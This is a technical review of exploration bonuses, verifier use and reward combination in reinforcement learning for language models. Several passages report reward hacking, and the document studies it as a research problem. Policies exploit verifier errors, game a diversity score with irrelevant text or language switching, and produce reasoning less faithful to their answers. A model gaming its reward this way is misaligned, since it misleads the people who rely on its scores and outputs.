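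Several teams have derived gradient estimates for max@k, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show how they are related. For each rollout i, they define

- u_i as the average best score over sets of k rollouts that include i
- v_i as the average best score over sets of k rollouts that leave i out
- w_i as the average best score over sets of k − 1 rollouts that leave i out.

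An earlier method, PKPO, uses u_i − w_i, the amount that the rollout adds to the other k − 1. Takashiro and colleagues use u_i − v_i, which compares sets of equal size. For example, if four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0 and k = 2, the success gets 1 under both methods. Each failure has u = 1/3, w = 1/3 and v = 2/3, so it gets 0 under PKPO and −1/3 under the new method.

Both estimates are correct on average, but PKPO's advantages are never negative, which adds noise. The new method reduced estimated gradient variance by 77.4% by the end of training for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Compared with PKPO, it also improved pass@256 by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, Chen and colleagues' formulas give the same relative advantages within each group, so the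 two sets of experiments support essentially the same method.

### Choosing problems by success rate

Verified outcomes can also determine which problems to sample. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the variance of the reward is

p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward with success probability p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 when p = 0.05. Other measures of a problem's usefulness also peak at p = 0.5. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the average absolute advantage in GRPO is 2√(p(1 − p)). *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is 99.2% at p = 0.5 and 33.7% at p = 0.05 or 0.95. As *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out, selection methods with different justifications therefore often pick similar problems.

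*Question Begets Question* (2026) selects training problems by how often the model solves them. It generates variants of competition problems, measures the model's success rate on each, and trains on the 300 solved closest to half the time, subject to limits that keep the original problems represented. Measuring success rates requires rollouts, however. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that *DAPO* still spends compute on rollouts it throws away, because it discards uninformative groups after sampling them.

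Predicting the success rate avoids this computation but can mislead. Suppose a predictor cannot distinguish problems the policy always solves from problems it never solves. If the two kinds are equally common, the best prediction for each problem is 50%, yet no group of attempts at the same problem will contain both successes and failures. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore trains its predictor on the variation in reward observed within each group.

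Reward variance also doesn't measure how much the policy can learn from a problem, or whether a solution would help with other problems. It is the same at success rates of 5% and 95%, although the harder problem offers far more room for improvement. A policy that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds 25% of the time. The variance is then three quarters of its maximum, so a selection rule may keep choosing that question.

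*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested whether problems the model solves about half the time are the best choice for training. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and updated each problem's success rate as the policy changed. Training only on medium-difficulty problems gave 64.5% accuracy. Moving from easy problems to moderately hard ones gave 65.9%, but continuing to the hardest group lowered accuracy to 64.1%. These are averages over three runs on one easy benchmark, and the decline may partly reflect the longer training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, for three base models, problems the model could solve within a limited number of rollouts helped more than problems it persistently failed.

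Selecting problems by current success rate can also neglect those the policy has already learned. In the overtraining study described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that some problems were solved early in training but not at the end. A rule that drops solved problems would detect such a loss only if it kept testing them.

### No successes and false successes

All of these methods need at least one success. When every rollout on a problem fails, there is no rare success to favour, and the estimated success rate is zero whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The narrowing described earlier can also spread from other problems to these, and Zhou argues that this can happen before training has sufficiently reinforced a rare correct solution.

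Verifiers can also reward false successes. An answer checker accepts a flawed argument that happens to end in the right answer, and it rejects a sound argument with a slip in the last line. False successes do more damage when the objective favours hard problems. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect rollouts, about 1% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong on a problem that the policy solves half the time, but 91% are wrong on a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts. The pass@8 objective gives the harder problem more than 100 times as much weight as the easier one.

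Chen and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by rewarding 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as the error rate rose. Systematic errors can be worse than random ones, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

The risk is greater when a language model acts as the verifier. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), models had to pick the correct proof from a pair of formal proofs, and most favoured whichever came first. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in formal proofs, chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 69.7%. Randomising the order prevents a policy from exploiting it, but these results show that the models' judgements depend on more than correctness.

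Limits on response length cause the opposite error. With a tight limit during training, unusual approaches that need longer responses would go unrewarded, just as unfinished solutions were counted as wrong because of such limits in the evaluations Yang examined.

### Training without a verifier

Many tasks have no verifier. For these, some methods reward the model's own confidence or agreement among its rollouts. With majority voting, for instance, a rollout receives a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one in the group and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that only one rollout finds therefore receives 0, although the unlikeliness reward would favour it.

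*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when training repeats this step. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), as in the earlier formula for the optimal policy. Suppose 40% of rollouts give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and the rest are scattered. With β = 1 and the reference reset after each round, three such updates raise the wrong answer's share to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the correct answer's share falls to 3.5%. The paper proves that the policy eventually gives only the initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays the most common and its share rises with each update.

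In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with majority voting at first matched or exceeded training with true answers on three mathematics benchmarks. Agreement among the rollouts then kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiments tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement and varied four training settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a response tended to make responses very short, while rewarding low entropy often filled them with repeated tokens.

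Whether such training helps depends on how often the model's confident answers are right. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, its most likely answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to correct and once from correct to wrong.

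Training with majority-vote rewards remained stable for 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The model also improved when it trained on the 40 problems of the competition used to test it. But accuracy on AIME 2024 rose even after training on 32 problems where almost all the majority answers were wrong. As with the random rewards described earlier, better test scores do not show that the reward identified good solutions.

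A model can also check its own work on tasks where checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is difficult, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Self-checking led to much higher accuracy than an entropy-based reward for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit their errors, but recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Self-checking also worked better with models already trained to follow instructions. The evidence comes from a single puzzle with exact rules, so it does not show that models could check an essay or a research plan as reliably.

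## Why combining signals can help, and when it does not

Every signal described so far rewards some attempts it shouldn't. A novelty bonus can reward gibberish, and an answer checker can reward a flawed argument that ends in the right number. Since gibberish rarely ends in the right number, an attempt that passes both tests is more likely to be useful than one that passes only one. This works only if the two signals make different mistakes, and training can make their mistakes more alike.

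### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 are useful. A novelty signal flags 90% of the useful attempts and 20% of the rest. A checker accepts 95% of the useful attempts and 10% of the rest.

Novelty flags 18 useful attempts and 196 useless ones, so 8% of the flagged attempts are useful. The checker accepts 19 useful attempts and 98 useless ones, so 16% of the accepted attempts are useful. If the two signals make their errors independently, an average of 17.1 useful and 19.6 useless attempts pass both tests, and the useful share rises to 47%.

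The result changes if the errors overlap. The table varies only how many of the checker's 98 false acceptances also count as novel.

| False acceptances that also count as novel | Useful share among attempts that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% (independent errors) | 47% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 100% | 15% |

At 90%, the novelty filter passes useful attempts and false acceptances at the same rate, so it adds nothing to the checker. At 100%, the combination is slightly worse than the checker alone, because the novelty filter discards about two useful attempts and none of the false acceptances. A second filter therefore helps only if, among the attempts the first filter accepted, it passes useful ones at a higher rate than useless ones, which can't be determined from its accuracy over all attempts.

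The same condition applies to averaging scores from several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula for J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

A panel of J judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a much larger panel is equivalent to fewer than two. Disagreement among the judges can't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would for a better response, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside check.

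Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this limit in practice. Combining several reward models reduced exploitation of their errors, and it worked better when the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploitation remained because all the models had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors.

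### How training makes the errors overlap

Even if the errors start out independent, training changes which attempts the policy makes, and rewarding attempts that pass both tests also reinforces the useless ones that pass. Suppose each round of training in the invented example doubles the frequency of everything that passes both tests, relative to everything else. The share of false acceptances that count as novel then rises from 20% to 67% after three rounds and 94% after six. By the sixth round, the useful share is 45% under the checker alone and 47% under both tests, so the novelty test adds almost nothing.

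The useful share stays at 47% in this calculation because the numbers of useful and useless attempts that pass both tests grow at the same rate. The share would fall if the number of useless ones grew faster, which could happen if one trick fools the checker on many problems while each useful solution works on only one.

Researchers disagree about how often training amplifies such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that RLVR is robust to wrongly accepted answers and any exploitation comes from the base model, and another that RLVR amplifies even rare exploits. The paper argues that sharing parameters across prompts can either suppress or amplify exploitation. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's acceptance rate rose while correctness fell when wrongly accepted answers were most common at the start. When they were least common, acceptance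 and correctness both rose throughout.

The checker's accuracy also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each response against a list of criteria. A weak checker agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and a strong one 92%. The training reward rose sharply under the weak checker, but the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. The reward and the panel's scores rose together when the strong checker was used.

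Searching more candidates also makes it more likely that the system picks one the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the expected overestimate of its quality is at most a fixed offset plus a term proportional to √(log K). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by 73%. The term also grows with the variance of the judges' average error, so combining judges that make different errors lowers the bound.

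### Adding, multiplying, gating and ranking

The next table shows scores for four invented responses. Correctness c is 0 or 1, and novelty n is 0.9 for a novel response and 0.1 for a familiar one.

| Response | c + 0.5n | c + 2n | c × n | c + 0.5cn | Separate bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, novel | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Correct, familiar | 1.05 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
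| Wrong, novel | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

Adding the signals works only with a suitable weight. With a weight of 2 on novelty, the novel mistake outscores the familiar correct response. Multiplying removes any reward for mistakes, but it also leaves the familiar correct response with almost no reward. Gating, the fourth formula, gives the novelty bonus only to correct responses and leaves their ordinary reward unchanged. The last column ranks responses by correctness first, then by novelty within the correct group and within the wrong group.

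Normalisation can change the effect of a carefully chosen weight. *GDPO* (2026) points out that if GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, two rollouts with totals of 0 and 2 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 1. A rollout that earns both rewards then gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. The paper instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, but this magnifies small differences. If the novelty scores in a group range only from 0.50 to 0.52, normalisation makes that gap about as large as the one between right and wrong answers.

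Combined signals can also overlap. A surprisal bonus and a novelty bonus may both rise with unusual wording, so their sum rewards it twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove the shared variation before adding rewards. They prove that with two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, this correction makes the lighter one's weight negative once their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the lighter one, which rewarded correct formatting, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, their method raised the training reward in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve.

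Developers can also use the signals one after another. In the two-stage training on logic puzzles described earlier, a pass@k reward first encouraged varied attempts, and an ordinary reward then made the model reliable. Using separate stages avoids having to choose a weight, but the second stage can undo the first stage's gains.

Another option is to use one signal to propose attempts and another to select among them. In the invented example, a developer who screens for novelty first checks only 214 attempts instead of 1,000. The final selection is the same as with gating, so this order is useful when checking is expensive, as in the protein experiment described earlier. If only the checker sets the reward, the policy also gets no extra reward for making a mistake look novel. Training the policy on the selected attempts still creates some pressure toward novel mistakes, because those that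 fool the checker are overrepresented in its training data.

### Multiplying diversity by quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply two scores in a method called DARLING. A trained classifier sorts the responses to a prompt into groups with the same meaning. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group, and the reward is

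reward = quality × diversity

For mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For writing and general instructions, it comes from a reward model.

On four mathematics competitions, DARLING improved both accuracy and the range of problems solved:

| Model | Gain over GRPO, pass@1 | Gain over GRPO, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 3.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.9 points | 10.2 points |

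On a test of variety, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.28 distinct responses before training, 2.08 after training with GRPO, and 5.49 after training with DARLING. The DARLING model also won more comparisons than the GRPO model on a general writing benchmark, 55.2% against 48.7%.

Multiplying was not clearly better than adding. Normalising the two scores and adding them gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct responses. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, adding did slightly better, with 69.2% against 68.8%. The main advantage of multiplying is that it needs no weight, but it can penalise correct responses. Suppose six of eight rollouts solve a problem in the same way, one solves it differently and one fails. Each of the six has a diversity of 2/7, so its reward is 0.29. This is below the group's average of 0.34, so the update makes the usual correct solution less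 likely.

The choice of diversity measure mattered more. Li and colleagues also tried counting four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. In mathematics, this lowered pass@1 to 22.5, compared with 23.4 for GRPO and 26.9 for DARLING. The policy raised its diversity score by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Multiplying by correctness did not stop this, because the checker tests only the answer, which the irrelevant text did not change. Both signals therefore failed on the same responses, as in the bottom row of the first table.

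DivPO, an earlier method used as a baseline, first selects high-quality responses, then trains the model to prefer the most diverse of these over the least diverse response. It preserved more variety than GRPO, with 4.34 distinct responses, but won only 43.5% of the comparisons.

### Effective entropy

To avoid rewarding variety among mistakes, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, gate entropy with the verifier's result. For a response y with reward r(y) of 0 or 1, they define effective entropy as

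H_eff = −Σ r(y) π(y) log π(y)

Wrong responses add nothing to effective entropy. The policy in the earlier example gives one correct response half the time, so its effective entropy is 0.347 nats whether the other half is a single wrong response or is spread over 100 different ones. If the policy splits the correct half evenly between two solutions, effective entropy doubles to 0.693 nats.

The measure combines accuracy with variety. If Z is the chance of a correct response, then

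H_eff = Z × (entropy among correct responses) − Z log Z

Effective entropy can therefore rise because the policy is right more often, even if its solutions are no more varied.

The difference between the two kinds of entropy is largest at the theoretical optimum. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and a plain entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the best policy makes each correct response exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as each wrong one. If there are a million wrong responses for every correct one, this policy is still wrong 98% of the time. With an effective entropy bonus, the best policy gives only correct responses, all with equal probability.

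VEPO, the training method that Fu and colleagues built on this measure, adds β × H_eff to the GRPO objective, with β = 0.0001. The gradient of H_eff multiplies the usual policy-gradient direction for each rollout by

−r(y) × ( 1 + log π(y) )

A correct response with a log-probability of −100 gets a weight of 99, one with −300 gets 299, and a wrong response gets zero. The weight is negative only if the response's probability is above 1/e, or about 37%, which a long solution practically never reaches. VEPO therefore reinforces every correct rollout, and reinforces rarer ones more strongly. It does this even when every rollout in a group is correct, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. It adds nothing when every rollout is wrong.

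Fu and colleagues trained two distilled models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. Accuracy and pass@32 are averages over the benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, pass@32 | 7B, accuracy | 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 77.2 |
| GRPO with plain entropy bonus | 48.7 | 69.5 | 59.2 | 76.9 |
| GRPO with Cheng and colleagues' entropy term | 46.8 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 77.6 |
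| AEPO, which keeps entropy near a target | 48.5 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 78.1 |
| Same extra weight for every correct rollout | 49.2 | 70.8 | 59.9 | 77.7 |
| VEPO | 50.6 | 71.6 | 61.1 | 78.5 |

VEPO beat GRPO by between 1.9 and 2.4 accuracy points in each of three training runs per model. The second-to-last row is a control that keeps the gate but ignores how rare each correct response is. It achieved a little over a third of the accuracy gain for the smaller model and almost half for the larger one. Part of VEPO's benefit therefore comes simply from reinforcing successes more. Long responses also get larger weights because their probabilities are lower, but dividing by length barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's results.

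The pass@32 results are mixed. VEPO beat GRPO on five of six benchmarks with the smaller model and on all six with the larger one, although three of the larger model's gains were 0.3 points or less. It had the highest pass@32 of all the methods tested on three benchmarks with the smaller model and on only one with the larger. Its average lead over AEPO at 7 billion parameters was 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1.

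Pass@32 also rises with accuracy, so Fu and colleagues measured variety separately. They took 441 problems that both 7-billion-parameter models had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, drew eight correct solutions per problem from each model and grouped them by strategy. VEPO's solutions fell into 2.68 groups on average and GRPO's into 2.31. This is good evidence that VEPO produces more varied solutions to problems that both models solve often, but the test did not include problems that neither could solve.

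The gate is only as good as the verifier. If the verifier accepts a fraction γ of wrong responses at random and rejects a fraction α of correct ones, the measured quantity averages

γ × (ordinary entropy) + (1 − α − γ) × H_eff

False acceptances partly restore the plain entropy bonus, including its reward for varied mistakes. When the researchers added 10% false acceptances to the smaller model's training, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 48.8 with VEPO and from 48.4 to 46.8 with GRPO. VEPO kept most of its lead over GRPO, but the added errors were random. If the verifier made systematic errors, the weights would favour rare ways of exploiting them. Even with an accurate verifier, gating does not make every bonus safe, as the next section shows for novelty.

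### Majority voting with novelty

Without answer keys, some methods reward agreement with the majority, which can drive out correct minority answers, as described earlier. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, use majority voting for stability and novelty for variation. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives each valid response a reward in one of two bands:

- 0.5 + 0.5u if it agrees with the majority answer
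- −1 + 0.5u if it does not.

The novelty score u, which runs from 0 to 1, is computed from sentence embeddings of the reasoning. It is high when a response differs both from the others in its group and from its nearest neighbour among all the rollouts. Any majority response gets a higher reward than any minority response, regardless of novelty. The method also includes an entropy bonus and clip-higher.

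Zhou and colleagues compared it with TTRL, which uses only the majority vote. They used each method to train a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems without answers. The table shows results on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 | 42.0 |

Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL led by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16. The importance of novelty varied between runs. Removing it from the run in the table lowered pass@16 to 37.4, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8. In training on the larger MATH-500 set, removing novelty lowered AIME 2024 scores more than removing either of the other two parts.

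The combination also kept correct alternatives available when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of the MATH-500 run, the share of such problems with at least one correct minority response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. By step 180, EVOL-RL's share had fallen back to 50.9%, about where it had started. Preserving a correct minority answer does not guarantee that it will become the majority.

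To test what happens when novelty becomes too strong, the researchers replaced the factor of 0.5 in front of u with other values:

| Factor for novelty | MATH-500, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 12.1 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.8 | 19.0 | 43.2 |
| 1.0 | 77.4 | 17.1 | 35.7 |
| 1.5 | 59.6 | 5.8 | 24.0 |
| 2.0 | 36.4 | 4.4 | 16.4 |

The bands touch at 1.5 and overlap at 2.0, but scores already fall at 1.0, where every majority response still outranks every minority one. So besides ranking majority responses first, the reward must keep the differences due to novelty small. One likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a large novelty term can give an ordinary majority response a negative advantage.

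The novelty score also responds to wording. When another model rewrote 300 solutions without changing their steps, the rewrites had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Zhou and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the score follows the reasoning. But identical texts would have a similarity of 1, so rewording alone produced about half the distance found between different solutions. A majority vote is no better than an answer checker at correcting this.

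### Blending three measures of uncertainty

The methods above pair signals from different families. *SELAUR* combines three measures from the same family, all computed from the policy's next-token probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SELAUR*, add together

- entropy, divided by its maximum possible value
- least confidence, which is one minus the probability of the most likely token
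- margin, a score that rises as the two most likely tokens become closer in probability.

An agent that completes its task earns the ordinary reward. One that fails earns a smaller reward based on its uncertainty, so unsure failures score higher than confident ones. Effective entropy, by contrast, rewards only successes.

Least confidence, margin and entropy measure different properties of the token distribution. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the rest. If the rest is instead spread evenly over ten rivals, least confidence stays at 0.5, the margin score falls from its maximum, and entropy rises from 0.693 to 1.84 nats.

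However, all three measures depend on the same probabilities, so no weighting of them can separate the harmless choice between "so" and "thus" from real ignorance. As in the invented example, blending them can reduce errors that only one measure makes, but not errors that all three make.

The ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a suitable product:

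| Measures used | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 67.6 |
| Entropy | 85.0 | 72.7 |
| Least confidence | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| Margin | 78.3 | 63.3 |
| Entropy and least confidence | 82.6 | 69.5 |
| Least confidence and margin | 85.9 | 65.6 |
| Entropy and margin | 85.8 | 71.9 |
| All three | 88.1 | 76.6 |

All three measures together did best, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the measures complementing each other. The results for pairs do not support this explanation well. No pair had a higher success rate than entropy alone. Margin lowered the success rate when used alone or added to either of the other measures, but adding it to entropy and least confidence together raised the rate by seven points.

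Chance could account for part of this pattern. Each success rate matches a whole number out of 256, which suggests 256 test episodes. That would give each rate a standard error of about three points, not counting variation between training runs. The full method's advantage over the version without uncertainty rewards was also much smaller in other tests. It was 0.4 points on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.8 and 2.3 points on ALFWorld's household tasks with the smaller and larger models.

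## Separating the exploring model from the model that is kept

An exploration bonus changes the same parameters that developers later deploy, so any damage it does stays in the final model. An alternative is to let one process explore freely and pass only its checked results to another. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) showed in *First return, then explore* that this can work well in video games. Their method, Go-Explore, stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one by restoring the game's saved state, and explores from there with random actions. It keeps the best sequence of actions it has found for each situation. These sequences can fail if the game responds slightly differently, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances.

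In *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploration reached 24,758 points and the trained policy averaged 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. The policy could beat the demonstrations because it learned from ten exploration runs and optimised the score more finely. The second phase can also lower the score, as in *Gravitar*, where it fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

### How Exploration-Distillation works

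In October 2026, Punjwani and Goldblum applied this pattern to RLVR in a method called Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis). Training with the bonus can damage a model's other abilities, and a mathematics reward does not detect that damage. ExpDis therefore applies the bonus only to separate explorer models and trains a student model on the text of their solutions, so the student does not inherit the explorers' altered parameters.

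One round has four steps:

1. One or more explorers start as copies of the current model and train with DAPO and a novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps a solution only if its answer is correct, it ends within a token limit and it contains no repetitive loops. It then takes the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the model that the explorers started from, learns to imitate these solutions through supervised fine-tuning.
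4. The student trains with DAPO on the ordinary reward, without a bonus.

The explorer's reward is

r = correctness + λ × novelty × [1 if correct, 0 if not] + length penalty

The correctness score is +1 or −1, and the length penalty lies between −1 and 0. Every correct rollout therefore scores at least 0 and every wrong one at most −1, no matter how large λ is. The main experiments measure novelty with random network distillation on the model's hidden states.

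Each round's student is the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Over four rounds, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, and each round uses new training problems. This schedule worked better than keeping λ at 0.5.

The filter does not select for novelty, so exploration reaches the student only through the range of problems the explorers solve and the kinds of solutions they write. Keeping one solution per problem stops easy problems from dominating. If an explorer solves an easy problem in all 16 rollouts and a hard one in a single rollout, the student sees one solution to each, rather than 16 solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem.

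### Results in mathematics

Each method used 300 reinforcement learning updates, except for one DAPO run that used 1,200. ExpDis used 200 for the explorers and 100 for the student. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 | 76.2 |
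| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| ExpDis, full method | 51.8 | 83.0 |

The full method also beat DAPO on the other two models. Pass@64 rose from 81.1 to 87.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 60.1 to 72.6 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. Unlike many of the RLVR runs described earlier, ExpDis raised pass@64 well above the starting model's score for all three models.

Two baselines in the table can't count as evidence until their scores are explained. For all three models and all seven published values of k, the longer DAPO run scores within 0.01 points of the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and one round of ExpDis. DAPO with a novelty bonus scores three quarters of the way from the untrained model to ordinary DAPO, with the same precision. Separate training runs would practically never produce such a pattern. The scores for ordinary DAPO and ExpDis do not show it, so the comparison at 300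 updates is more trustworthy. It remains uncertain whether longer training would close the gap and exactly how much a direct bonus lowers scores in mathematics.

The setting is also narrow. All three models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, all the training is on mathematics, and each update uses only four problems. In 300 updates, DAPO improved the smallest model's pass@1 by 2.2 points, so the comparison covers only the start of what could be a much longer run. Just over half of one-round ExpDis's gain over DAPO came from AIME 2026, a set of 30 problems where accuracy rose from 37.7 to 46.3.

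### The cost of a direct bonus

The run that added novelty directly to DAPO used the same gated reward as the explorers, so wrong answers earned no bonus. When Punjwani and Goldblum tested the model on five benchmarks of knowledge, logical reasoning and instruction following, it still performed worse than the starting model, even though its mathematics had improved. Gating therefore does not protect abilities that the verifier never tests. ExpDis avoided this loss of general ability.

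The losses were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum suspect that they would accumulate in larger runs but did not test this. ExpDis risks forgetting, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on outside text can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. The damage is probably limited here because the text comes from models closely related to the student and each round includes at most 500 solutions.

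### Which parts of the method matter

The choice of novelty measure affected accuracy moderately. With one round on Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy was 48.9 with random network distillation, 48.1 with an elliptical bonus, and 47.4 with a bonus for distance from the nearest earlier solutions. All three were higher than DAPO's 45.6.

Removing either the filter or the student's reinforcement learning eliminated the gain on AIME 2024:

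| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.05 |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered solutions, then DAPO | 49.79 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered solutions only | 49.84 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered solutions, then DAPO | 52.76 |

Each score comes from 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 1,920 answers, and the first three scores differ by at most five correct answers. The complete procedure produced 52 more correct answers than DAPO. This supports using both steps, although the test covers one model and one small benchmark. Selecting short, clean solutions matters less than the table might suggest. With three explorers, the average over the five benchmarks was 48.95 when every correct solution was kept and 49.47 with the full filter.

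These tests do not isolate the contribution of novelty. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 also fine-tuned a model on correct solutions from a reinforcement learning run and then trained it again, so some of the gain from ExpDis may come from reusing correct solutions in this way. Separating the two effects would require running the same procedure with λ = 0, but the published table of bonus weights starts at 0.25. The best evidence that the bonus matters is that the student's accuracy varied with λ and peaked near 0.5.

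Punjwani and Goldblum also varied how they divided the 300 updates. Adding rounds raised pass@1 more than adding parallel explorers, and combining the two worked best. The gains stopped beyond four rounds and three explorers. At that point each explorer had only 16 or 17 updates per round, so with more updates, additional rounds and explorers might still help.

### How far the explorers can go

Developers can push a separate explorer much harder towards novelty than a model they intend to keep, but the benefit to the student has a limit. The next table shows how many distinct final answers Qwen3-1.7B gave per AIME 2024 problem after one round. The starting model gave 8.9.

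| Bonus weight λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2.0 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

At the largest weight, the student's answers and wording were both less varied than the starting model's. The student was still more accurate than before training, so the filter prevented much of the damage, but the extra exploration no longer carried over to the student.

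The number of distinct answers is also a poor measure of useful variety. Each problem has one correct answer, so an explorer that averages 23.6 different answers per problem is giving more than 22 wrong ones. A better measure groups solutions by their approach, using the classifier that Li and colleagues built for DARLING. By that measure, the full method produced about 1.5 times as many groups per solution as DAPO on the same problems.

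The novelty bonus typically made the explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning it supported the final answer less well. This effect was mild by the last round. The filter cannot reliably remove solutions with unfaithful reasoning, because it checks the answer, length and repetition but not the reasoning.

### Temporary changes to the sampling policy

Training a separate explorer is the most complete form of separation. Other methods alter the policy only while it generates rollouts, then use those rollouts to update an unaltered version. In *EEPO* (2025), for example, a copy of the policy generates four of a group's eight rollouts, takes one training step that makes those four less likely, and then generates the other four. The ordinary GRPO update uses all eight but changes only the original policy. Each iteration starts with a fresh copy.

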